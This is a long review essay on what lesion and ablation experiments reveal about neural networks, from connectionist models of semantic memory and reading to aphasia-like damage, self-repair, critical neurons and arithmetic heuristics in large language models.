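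The scoring exaggerates the difference between the categories. Farah and McClelland also measured how well the pattern over the meaning units matched the correct one, on a scale where the intact network scores 1. With 80% of the visual units removed, the match was 0.40 for living things and 0.50 for non-living things. The gap in correct answers was much larger, at 58 points, because an answer counts as correct as long as the right item is still the closest match. A patient who fails almost every item in a category may likewise still know a good deal about it.

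People who cannot identify living things usually have trouble with non-visual facts about them too, which seemed to contradict Warrington's idea. One patient identified only 58% of animals from easy descriptions such as "king of the jungle". In the network, destroying visual units also degraded the patterns over the functional units, more for living things than for nonliving ones. The units in a pattern keep one another active, and a living thing's two or so functional units relied on about 16 visual ones for most of their support. Farah and McClelland call this a need for "critical mass". Mutual support helps a distributed memory survive small lesions, but a large lesion can remove so much of that support that the surviving knowledge becomes inaccessible.

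The model has separate visual and functional units, and its double dissociation is a sign of that division. A researcher who inferred separate stores for living and non-living things would have been wrong about what the division was. The result held in four variants of the model, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units and a much more fragile one trained without shrinking the connections. This doesn't prove that the brain works the same way. In 1998 Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued that evolution has given people specialised systems for animals and plants, and damage to such systems would also produce patients like JBR.

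### Concrete and abstract words

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) looked for a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. On the standard logic, this crossover suggests separate mechanisms for the two kinds of word.

Plaut used a network from his work with Shallice. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with ten hidden units between letters and meaning and another ten between meaning and sound. The meaning units and the sound units each had a clean-up loop with ten more units. The network learned to read 40 words aloud through their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

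Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both paths, but, as *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words benefited more from the clean-up loop and relied less on the direct path from the letters. Concrete words have many features, so the loop can fill in what a weak signal from the letters leaves out. The loop helps abstract words less, so they are impaired more when that signal is weak and less when the loop fails.

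The location of the damage did not fully determine the deficit. When Plaut repeated random lesions to the same set of connections, some produced the opposite deficit from the usual one. This matters because neuropsychologists tend to publish their most striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* uses simulations of a network with a single mechanism to argue that apparent dissociations can be just the tails of a bell curve.

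Luck can produce such cases when few words are involved. Suppose a patient knew 20 concrete and 20 abstract words before an injury, and each word independently has an even chance of surviving. The probability that the patient keeps at least 40 percentage points more of the concrete words than of the abstract ones is 0.8%, and the reverse is equally likely. Among 1,000 such patients, about eight would show each deficit. With 200 words of each kind, the probability of each deficit falls below one in a trillion. People know thousands of words, so luck with individual words cannot explain a deficit across a whole category. Luck with individual units could explain one, but only if some units mattered a great deal.

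### Larger networks

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater lesioned networks of different sizes that had learned a mixture of regular and irregular items. In small networks, random damage sometimes impaired the irregular items more and sometimes the regular ones. In larger networks, only the first pattern remained, so the double dissociation became a single one. Regular items survive better because many training examples strengthen the same connections.

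Bullinaria explains the effect of network size by comparing the input each hidden unit sends to an output unit with that output unit's total input. Removing a hidden unit that contributes more than the total reverses the total's sign. Many contributions exceeded the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few did in one with 100. Bullinaria found that avoiding such effects can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. In a smaller network, a single unit can act as a module.

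Because the brain is very large, this makes a crossover in patients better evidence of some real difference than the smallest simulations suggested. But the problem raised by Farah and McClelland's model and Plaut's remains. Their double dissociations depended on lesions to parts of a network that played different roles, and those roles would still differ if each part had more units. Bullinaria agrees that Plaut's result is consistent with his own and thinks they now disagree only about whether to call the two lesion sites "modules".

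Bullinaria also found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and presented the irregular ones about 30 times as often. Frequency protected the irregular items, while regularity protected the others. Light damage mostly impaired the regular items, and heavy damage mostly impaired the irregular ones. He obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections at suitable levels. This requires a precise balance between frequency and regularity, but something like that balance occurs in real languages, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

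Chater concluded that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to discover the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence. That seems right, because a crossover rules out explanations based only on difficulty or the amount of damage, but doesn't show which difference between the patients, or between the tasks, is responsible.

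### The same lesion site in two diseases

In 2007, Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggested that the kind of damage might also explain why patients differ, based on two diseases that affect the front of the temporal lobes. People who have had herpes encephalitis often know less about living things than about artefacts, while people with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge, usually lose both about equally. In their model, adding noise to the connections produced the first pattern and cutting connections produced the second.

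Guest and colleagues re-examined this model of animals and man-made objects. One of their two replications succeeded and the other failed, because the effects of noise and cutting connections changed with the training items. The explanation of the two diseases therefore depends on which set of training items better represents what people learn about the world. Earlier modellers had some reason to ignore what kind of damage they used, since Plaut and Shallice had found equivalent deficits whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise.

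### Language models and people with aphasia

In 2026 several groups lesioned large language models, which were not designed to imitate patients. They compared the damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the picture-naming results of 278 patients with aphasia by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They used a standard aphasia test of 175 pictures and kept the 158 that the intact model named correctly. An automatic classifier sorted each answer into one of seven categories: correct, no response, a non-existent word, or a real word related to the right one in meaning, in sound, in both or in neither.

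Each lesion affected one of the 40 layers in the language part of the model. Yang and colleagues randomly selected 10% to 100% of the layer's units and added noise to their connections. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0 times each connection's strength, enough to reverse the sign of 18 to 31% of the affected connections. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, with 50 random draws of each.

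On average, correct answers fell gradually from 96.5% under the mildest damage to 0.6% under the most severe. Damage to early layers mostly made the model give no answer, while errors of meaning, such as "corn" for peas, came mainly from damage to the middle and later layers.

For 97.8% of the patients, at least one run matched six or more of the seven categories, to within the variation that people show when they take the test twice. For 79.5%, a run matched all seven. These high figures come from choosing the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. When Yang and colleagues kept each patient's best combination but took the median result over the 50 draws, the share with at least six matches fell to 55.8%. In another check, they picked only five combinations at random and matched at least six categories for 35% of patients, compared with 26% when they drew the count for each category independently.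 The damaged model seems to combine errors in somewhat human proportions, but its advantage over independent draws is much smaller than the 97.8% figure suggests.

Some patients tend to answer with real words that sound like the right one, but the model rarely did. These errors made up about 38% of that group's answers and, averaged over layers, never more than about 3.5% of the model's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores words, which doesn't let it look up a word by its sound.

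Yang and colleagues compared noise with outright removal using an earlier set of 81 patients. Across random draws, the number of patients matched in at least six categories ranged from 74 to 81 with noise, from 60 to 76 when the chosen units' connections were deleted, and from 48 to 81 when the connections were set to zero. They suggest that removal has more variable effects because some sets of units are critical and others redundant. This is plausible because, as in NETtalk, many independent random changes partly cancel out, so noise should cause a similar disturbance whichever units are drawn. The effect of removal depends more on whether the draw includes one of the few units that the rest cannot replace.

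One reason for caution is that, according to the paper, deletion and zeroing both silence the units completely, yet the results varied more than twice as much with zeroing (a coefficient of variation of 23.6%, compared with 9.5%). With only six to ten draws per method, chance or some detail of the software may partly explain the difference. Removal also has no noise level to adjust, so it probably produced fewer distinct kinds of damage to match to patients. And noise gave stable results only for the number of patients matched. The drop from 97.8% to 55.8% shows that the choice of units affected by noise often mattered a great deal for an individual patient.

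Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They took five models with about a billion weights each and set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. They then used another language model to check the damaged models' answers, and 6,000 samples from people with and without aphasia, for the same list of symptoms. Every symptom appeared in the damaged models, but in different proportions from the human samples. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' answers, while 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' answers got stuck in repetition. The models always picked the most likely next word, which probably inflated their repetition.

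Damage to attention and damage to the neuron blocks caused slightly different mixtures of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after damage to attention and in 59.4% after damage to the neuron blocks. In a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, which is consistent with Bullinaria's point about size.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Roll and colleagues compared typical lesions with typical patients, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for the lesion that best fitted each patient. A large model can break in so many ways that some of the resulting deficits will resemble those of patients, even if most do not.

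*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that make a model write like people with Broca's aphasia, who speak in broken, ungrammatical fragments, or like people with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but make little sense. The search removed each attention head by itself, and a classifier trained on patients' speech scored the model's version of the Cinderella story or its instructions for making a sandwich. The search then removed the highest-scoring heads together until the classifier gave the target aphasia more than a 50% probability, and restored any heads that proved unnecessary. Across 11 models and the two tasks, it found a Broca-like lesion in 15 of 22 cases and a Wernicke-like lesion in 17.

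These lesions are weaker evidence of separate circuits for grammar and for making sense than the standard logic implies. When the search found both lesions for the same model and task, they typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller one. If removing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too. On other prompts the lesions did general damage, and only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia.

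A search over many possible lesions can thus find selective deficits that reflect the test more than the network. The same could happen when researchers ablate a network trained on arithmetic or Othello and find that it fails on some problems but not others. This pattern would be better evidence of a separate rule if the network also failed on new problems that the rule should cover and still solved new problems that the rule should not cover.

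## Removing layers and neurons from deep networks

Deep networks can have dozens or even hundreds of layers, and deleting a whole layer does much cruder damage than silencing one unit. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from residual networks and argued that, because performance declined smoothly, such a network is an ensemble. In a residual network, a design for image recognition, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. A block that receives y and computes f(y) passes on y + f(y), so deleting the block means passing on y alone. Transformers later used the same arrangement.

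Veit and colleagues' main residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and sorted small photographs into ten classes. They compared it with a 15-layer network of an older design, VGG, in which each layer passes on only f(y). Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced it to guessing. Deleting any one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image, which mattered a little more. When they deleted random sets of blocks, the error rose smoothly from about 6% with all blocks intact to about 20% with ten gone, and performance dropped severely with 20 gone.

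### An ensemble of paths

Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting paths. In a residual network with two blocks, the output is

y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

In a residual network with two blocks, a signal has four possible paths, since it can pass through both blocks, either one alone, or neither. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴. Deleting a block removes half of them, whereas VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks. With ten blocks gone, 2⁴⁴ paths remain, about one in a thousand of the original number (Veit and colleagues give one in a million, which seems to be a slip). An ensemble's performance depends smoothly on how many members it has. Because error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles.

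A path survives only if it avoids every deleted block, so short paths survive more often. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through five blocks remain, 10% of those through ten, and 1.5% of those through 17. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the training signal came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that its paths were mostly of this length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

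That last experiment is better evidence for the importance of short paths than the damage curve is. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also supports their importance. A network with 14 layers and ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42%, about the same as two 110-layer networks of equal size (6.37% and 6.61%). A network with eight layers and 23 branches did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful. These results show that a wide, shallow network can perform as well as a deep one, but they don't establish how the deep one works. A mathematical analysis in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) adds a qualification. The network relies mostly on paths shorter than half its depth early in training, but the paths that matter get longer as training continues.

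The paths are also less separate than the members of a real ensemble. Block f₂ receives y + f₁(y) as its input, and because f₂ is not linear, its output is not the sum of what it would produce from y and from f₁(y) separately. Deleting f₁ therefore changes how f₂ processes y. A smooth average curve also doesn't require an ensemble, as the look-up table example showed.

### One estimate, refined in steps

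Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought the ensemble reading didn't explain why later blocks still work when deleting or shuffling earlier ones changes their input. They proposed that a group of successive blocks all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it, so a later block can still use its input when one improvement is missing.

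An idealised case shows that successive refinement is enough to produce a smooth curve. Suppose each block halves the error in an estimate. Ten blocks reduce the initial error to 1/1,024 of its size. Deleting any one of them leaves 1/512, and deleting any five leaves 1/32. Each block works on the previous one's result, so the smooth curve doesn't depend on blocks voting. The order of the blocks also makes no difference, which fits another finding by Veit and colleagues, that error rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks.

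The proposal also explains why the blocks that shrink the image matter more. According to Greff and colleagues, the network switches to a new kind of feature at these blocks, so the next block cannot use the earlier features. VGG makes this switch at every layer.

To test the idea, they measured how far each block's output in a 50-layer residual network was from the value its group was converging on, over 5,000 images. In the first three of the four groups, the average difference was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The last group tended to underestimate the value. The shrinking spread may be weaker evidence than it looks, because if the target was each group's own final output, a series of unrelated random steps would also get closer to its endpoint.

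### Networks that memorised their answers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used damage curves to compare networks that had learned a general pattern with networks that could only memorise. They shuffled some or all of the labels in a set of training images, so that no pattern connected those images to their labels. They then silenced units in random order and tested the networks on the training images.

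The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster, whether they were small networks for handwritten digits, 11-layer networks for photographs or 50-layer residual networks. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood damage better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, the area under the damage curve had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

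Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random loss is more likely to remove something it needs. Similarly, storing more pairs in the matrix memory leaves less margin for damage. Their result counts against reading a gentle decline as a sign of many special-purpose rules. A network that has memorised a separate answer for every image is about as far from a single general mechanism as a network can get, yet its performance declined more steeply.

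A unit that responds mainly to one class of image can still be dispensable. In the digit network, this selectivity had almost no correlation with the harm done by removing the unit (0.095). In the 11-layer network the correlation was negative (−0.43), so removing more selective units tended to do less harm.

### Self-repair in transformers

Language models tolerate the loss of whole layers too. In 2024 Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Accuracy fell most when the first or last layers were changed. Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some models with little loss on question-answering tests, although they chose layers that barely changed their input and briefly retrained the models afterwards.

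Deleting a layer may do little damage even if that layer was contributing to the model's output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with seven billion weights and prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays. A language model gives every possible next word a score and favours the word with the highest one. Each layer of a transformer adds to the list of numbers from which these scores are computed, so one can calculate how much a layer adds directly to the winning word's score. McGrath and colleagues compared this direct contribution with the drop in the score when they replaced the layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt.

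Ablating a layer should cause a drop at least as large as that layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose any input they used from it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In the worked examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The designers had trained this model without dropout, so it had not been trained with parts missing.

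McGrath and colleagues also noticed that late neuron blocks normally lower the winning word's score, and that they lowered it less after the ablation. This offsets damage without any redundancy. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the score and a later block always cancels half of what that layer adds. Ablating the layer removes the 4 but also the cancellation of 2, so the score drops by only 2, even though no other part has taken over the layer's job.

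When another part takes over for a removed one, the damage curve can be flat at first and then steep. For example, the right word might lead its closest rival by 3 points, with a main head contributing 3, a backup head 1, and everything else −1. If the main head is removed, the backup's contribution rises to 3.

| Heads removed | Lead of the right word | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Main head | 2 | 1 |
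| Backup head | 2 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | 4 |

Removing either head alone causes a loss of one point, and the answer stays right. An experimenter would then expect removing both to cause a loss of two points, but the loss is four and the answer is wrong. Removing only the main head also makes it look a third as important as it is.

Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to individual attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting. Part of the repair came from the way a transformer rescales its final list of numbers to a standard size before computing the scores. If an ablation makes these numbers smaller overall, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

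More recent work suggests that later layers offset earlier ones all the time, even in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the list. Their similarity score is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only built on one another's output, the score should be zero or positive. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), it averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If both layers add equally large amounts, a score of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

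The models learn this correction during training. In one OLMo model, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21%, and kept getting stronger. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on individual layers and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. They interpret this as one layer producing candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

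Removing a layer can therefore also remove the need for the next layer's correction, so part of what looks like a response to damage may be the next layer operating normally on a smaller input. This can't fully explain self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2, the model in which Kevin Wang and colleagues had described backup heads in 2022.

### A thousand random neurons or three chosen ones

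In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, however, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) broke 21 large language models by masking (setting to zero) between 3 and 45 neurons in each. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten words.

To find the neurons, they added noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked all neurons by how much their activity changed. They then masked neurons from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. These are some of the results on a standard collection of Wikipedia text:

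| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The three largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks afterwards, and Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions with rows of backslashes. Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 word pieces, so guessing evenly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The model's perplexity of 3.9 million is worse than that because it gives high probability to the wrong words. The effect in the last row of the table is much milder, and it counts as a collapse only under the tenfold criterion. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 neurons in that model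 without reaching a hundredfold increase.

By contrast, masking up to 1,000 random neurons in three models of about 70 billion weights raised perplexity only gradually, averaged over ten trials. But Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, so 1,000 is less than one in a million. Even on a narrower count of 2.4 million, which includes only the hidden neurons in the model's neuron blocks, 1,000 is 0.04%. The experiment shows that a few chosen neurons matter far more than typical ones, but it doesn't show how losing 10% or 50% of their neurons at random would affect these models.

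In smaller models, the same amount of random damage sometimes did harm. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random neurons in one component of Llama-3.2-1B in each of 100 trials. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. A spread that large suggests that most trials did moderate harm and a few were disastrous. The average alone would not show this difference, just as it did not with Lashley's rats.

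### Why the last neuron matters so much

Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The baseline perplexity was 17.9. Masking any one neuron raised it to at most 18.5, any two to at most 19.7, and any three to between 22.7 and 24.9. Masking all four raised it to 1.59 million. In Llama-3.2-3B, no combination of three raised perplexity above 30.2, but masking all four raised it to 387,000.

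They describe the critical neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which the survivors can partly compensate for a loss. The compensation seems more important than the coupling. If each neuron needed the others, losing one should have been enough to disable the circuit. The results look more like redundancy, with each of the four neurons able to keep some essential function going.

Random damage can produce a smooth average curve even when a network depends on a group like this. Suppose the matrix memory with 1,000 inputs and 101 stored pairs also needs at least one of four special units, and can only guess without them. If damage removes a random share d of all the parts, the chance of losing all four special units is d⁴. Average accuracy per bit is then 99.2% with 30% of the parts gone, 95.7% with half gone, 74.9% with 80% gone and 61.7% with 90% gone. The average declines smoothly, although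 each individual network drops to guessing when it loses its last special unit. Removing those four units first causes the same drop after destroying 0.4% of the parts.

Most of the critical neurons were in the first and last layers, in a component called the down-projection. A transformer's neuron block expands the list into a larger set of hidden neurons, and the down-projection combines their activity into an update the same size as the original list. Qin and colleagues suggest that this compression makes the down-projection a bottleneck, but that the middle layers refine their input step by step and have alternative routes around damage.

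Another of their experiments fits that explanation less well. They multiplied the activity of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors. At half strength, perplexity was 6.1, close to the normal 5.5. At 30% strength it was 2,194, and at zero, which silences the neurons, it was 3.85 million. But when they reversed the sign of the activity at full strength, perplexity was only 25.8. If these neurons carried detailed information, reversing their activity should disrupt the model at least as much as silencing them.

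The model may instead depend mainly on these neurons' values being large. Qin and colleagues mention a possible link with attention sinks, which are positions in the text, usually the first, that attention heads focus on when they have nothing more useful to attend to. Transformers often mark these positions with a few exceptionally large values. Losing those values could misdirect attention throughout the model, which would explain how so few neurons could affect every task. Qin and colleagues found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, so limited precision was not the cause, but the model could still have learned to depend on a few large values.

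### Gradual decline, then collapse

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search in two models that describe images. They ranked neurons using 300 images of each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and cups, then masked them starting with the highest-ranked and tested the models on new images. They measured perplexity and also the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image.

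LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing four neurons in the down-projection, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. Its perplexity rose from 2–3.3 to 10,800–22,100, depending on the object. It also collapsed after losing five neurons in the gate projection, another part of the neuron blocks. InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b collapsed only after losing 1,000 to 14,400 neurons in the down-projection.

With pictures of cars, both models degraded in two stages. As Lu and colleagues masked the first four neurons in LLaVA's gate projection, the CLIP score fell gradually from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Masking the fifth raised perplexity into the thousands, and the model produced no text. In InstructBLIP, the CLIP score fell from 30 to 20 over the first 1,100 neurons while perplexity rose modestly, then perplexity jumped sharply at 1,200. In both models, the CLIP score declined steadily before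 the sharp jump, of which perplexity alone would have given little warning.

Lu and colleagues suggest that errors build up as the model feeds its own words back in, until the layers can no longer correct them. Such feedback can cause a sudden collapse, as it does in a Hopfield network, but it cannot fully explain the collapse in language models. Qin and colleagues found the same sudden jump in perplexity on existing text, where the model's own output is not fed back in.

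The search method may also partly explain the difference between four neurons and a thousand or more. Both models use a version of the same language model, Vicuna, but Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons in LLaVA by activity alone and those in InstructBLIP by activity combined with the gradient (how sensitive the model's error is to each neuron). Qin and colleagues had found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in all three models they tested. InstructBLIP may therefore have a small critical group that the ranking did not place near the top. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest possible set.

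Damage to the parts that process images had a more selective effect. LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after Lu and colleagues masked 17 to 30% of the neurons in its vision encoder. Even then, the model still wrote fluently, and its perplexity rose no more than about fourfold.

### Specialised groups of neurons

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for some abilities and not others. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every hidden neuron, they estimated how much the difference in its activity between the two problems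 affected the model's choice of answer.

They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set, was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With sets of equal size, tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons and tasks in different domains about 6%. Random sets would share 0.1%. The groups are therefore specialised but overlap, and even closely related tasks depend mostly on different neurons.

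To test whether these neurons cause the behaviour, Han and colleagues gave a model one problem from a pair but set the top neurons to the values they would have had for the other problem. They always chose the neurons using one task and measured the damage on a different one. This avoids a weakness of the searches for aphasia-like lesions, which selected lesions by the symptom they were meant to produce. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Replacing language neurons lowered accuracy in the three reasoning domains by less than half a point.

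The evidence is weaker for some domains. The effect for social reasoning was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt template, which might account for some of their overlap. However, when Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones, the three reasoning domains did not separate clearly. That makes it less likely that the wording of the tasks produced the groups, though GPT-2 is also a far smaller model.

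For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets of neurons. The averages below give each domain equal weight.

| Share of hidden neurons replaced | Approximate number | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 900 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 17,700 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
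| 5% | 88,500 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Even this targeted damage causes no sudden collapse. Damaging the first 900 neurons lowers performance by 15 points, and damaging the next 87,600 lowers it by another 28, so the loss per neuron gets smaller further down the ranking. The damage also becomes less selective. The loss within the domain is 13 times the loss elsewhere at the smallest setting and less than three times at the largest. Damaging neurons at random and averaging over all the tasks could produce a smooth curve even with specialised groups like these, much as Hunter's localised cues could for rats.

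These losses are larger than removal alone would cause, because the replaced neurons push the model towards the other problem's answer. When Han and colleagues set the top 0.1% of neurons to zero, accuracy within the domain fell by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by less than one point.

Silencing about 1,800 hidden neurons that matter for a task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowers accuracy on related tasks by an average of five points. Qin and colleagues raised the same model's perplexity from 7.4 to 101 by masking 45 neurons chosen from a different ranking. Most of this increase was abrupt. On the passage they used for the search, the first 44 neurons raised perplexity less than 6.3-fold, and the 45th took it past tenfold. Accuracy and perplexity are different measures, so the sizes of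 the two effects are not directly comparable. But the same network can decline gradually when neurons are removed in one order and abruptly when they are removed in another, so a damage curve can't be interpreted as a property of the network without knowing the order of removal.

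## Ablation in networks said to run on many heuristics

Researchers who describe a transformer as a bag of heuristics usually choose which neurons to remove based on the rule those neurons seem to implement. They work out which inputs the rule should cover, remove the neurons, and check whether the network fails on those inputs more than on others.

### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They focused on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights, and used numbers up to 300. To find which parts of the model were involved, they replaced each part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end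 of the prompt, where the neuron blocks in the second half of the model build up the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of those 16 layers, or 1.5%, matter much, and the model could still do the arithmetic when the rest were set to their average values.

Many of the important neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a particular remainder after division, when it contains particular digits, or when the two operands are equal. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

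Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules automatically. If a rule covers k prompts, they listed the k prompts on which a neuron was most active and counted how many of these the rule covers. For rules about the answer, they also considered how strongly the neuron's output favours the right number. A neuron counted as implementing a rule if the overlap reached 60%, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator met this standard for at least one rule. The standard is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. An unrelated neuron would overlap by about 50% with a rule for even first numbers, which covers half of all prompts, but by only about 10% with a rule that covers a tenth of them.

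Nikankin and colleagues then silenced all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. On the covered prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. On the others it generally fell less. They give two reasons why the model still answered most of the covered prompts correctly. Some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that their rule should cover, and other rules also contribute to each answer.

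In a second experiment, they worked out which rules applied to each prompt and silenced the neurons that best fitted those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, silencing 25 such neurons in each of the middle and late layers brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They tested only prompts that the model normally answers correctly, which for Pythia are 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions.

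The argument for heuristics depends on these contrasts between prompts and between sets of neurons, and does not need a smooth damage curve. If silencing matched and unmatched neurons had produced the same gentle decline, the experiment would not have supported the idea of separate rules.

One objection to the second experiment is that the score matching a neuron to a rule about the answer already includes how much the neuron favours the right number, so the neurons chosen for a prompt will tend to be those that contribute most to its answer. Removing the largest contributions to one item would harm that item in a matrix memory too. The experiment on one rule at a time mostly avoids this problem, because a rule such as "the first number is even" covers tens of thousands of prompts and cannot be tailored to the 100 prompts tested.

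Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching rule neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model's errors therefore seem to come more from weak total support than from missing rules, much as errors in the matrix memory come from a small margin.

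### The same problems in words and code

If these neurons hold rules about numbers, they should also be active when the same problem appears in another form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models with equations, Python code and word problems. It ranked the neurons separately for each form, and the three sets of top-ranked neurons overlapped most when they included 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

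Setting the shared neurons to their average values quickly destroyed the model's preference for the right answer, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues also kept the shared neurons and set all the others in the later layers to their averages. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly all the model's performance.

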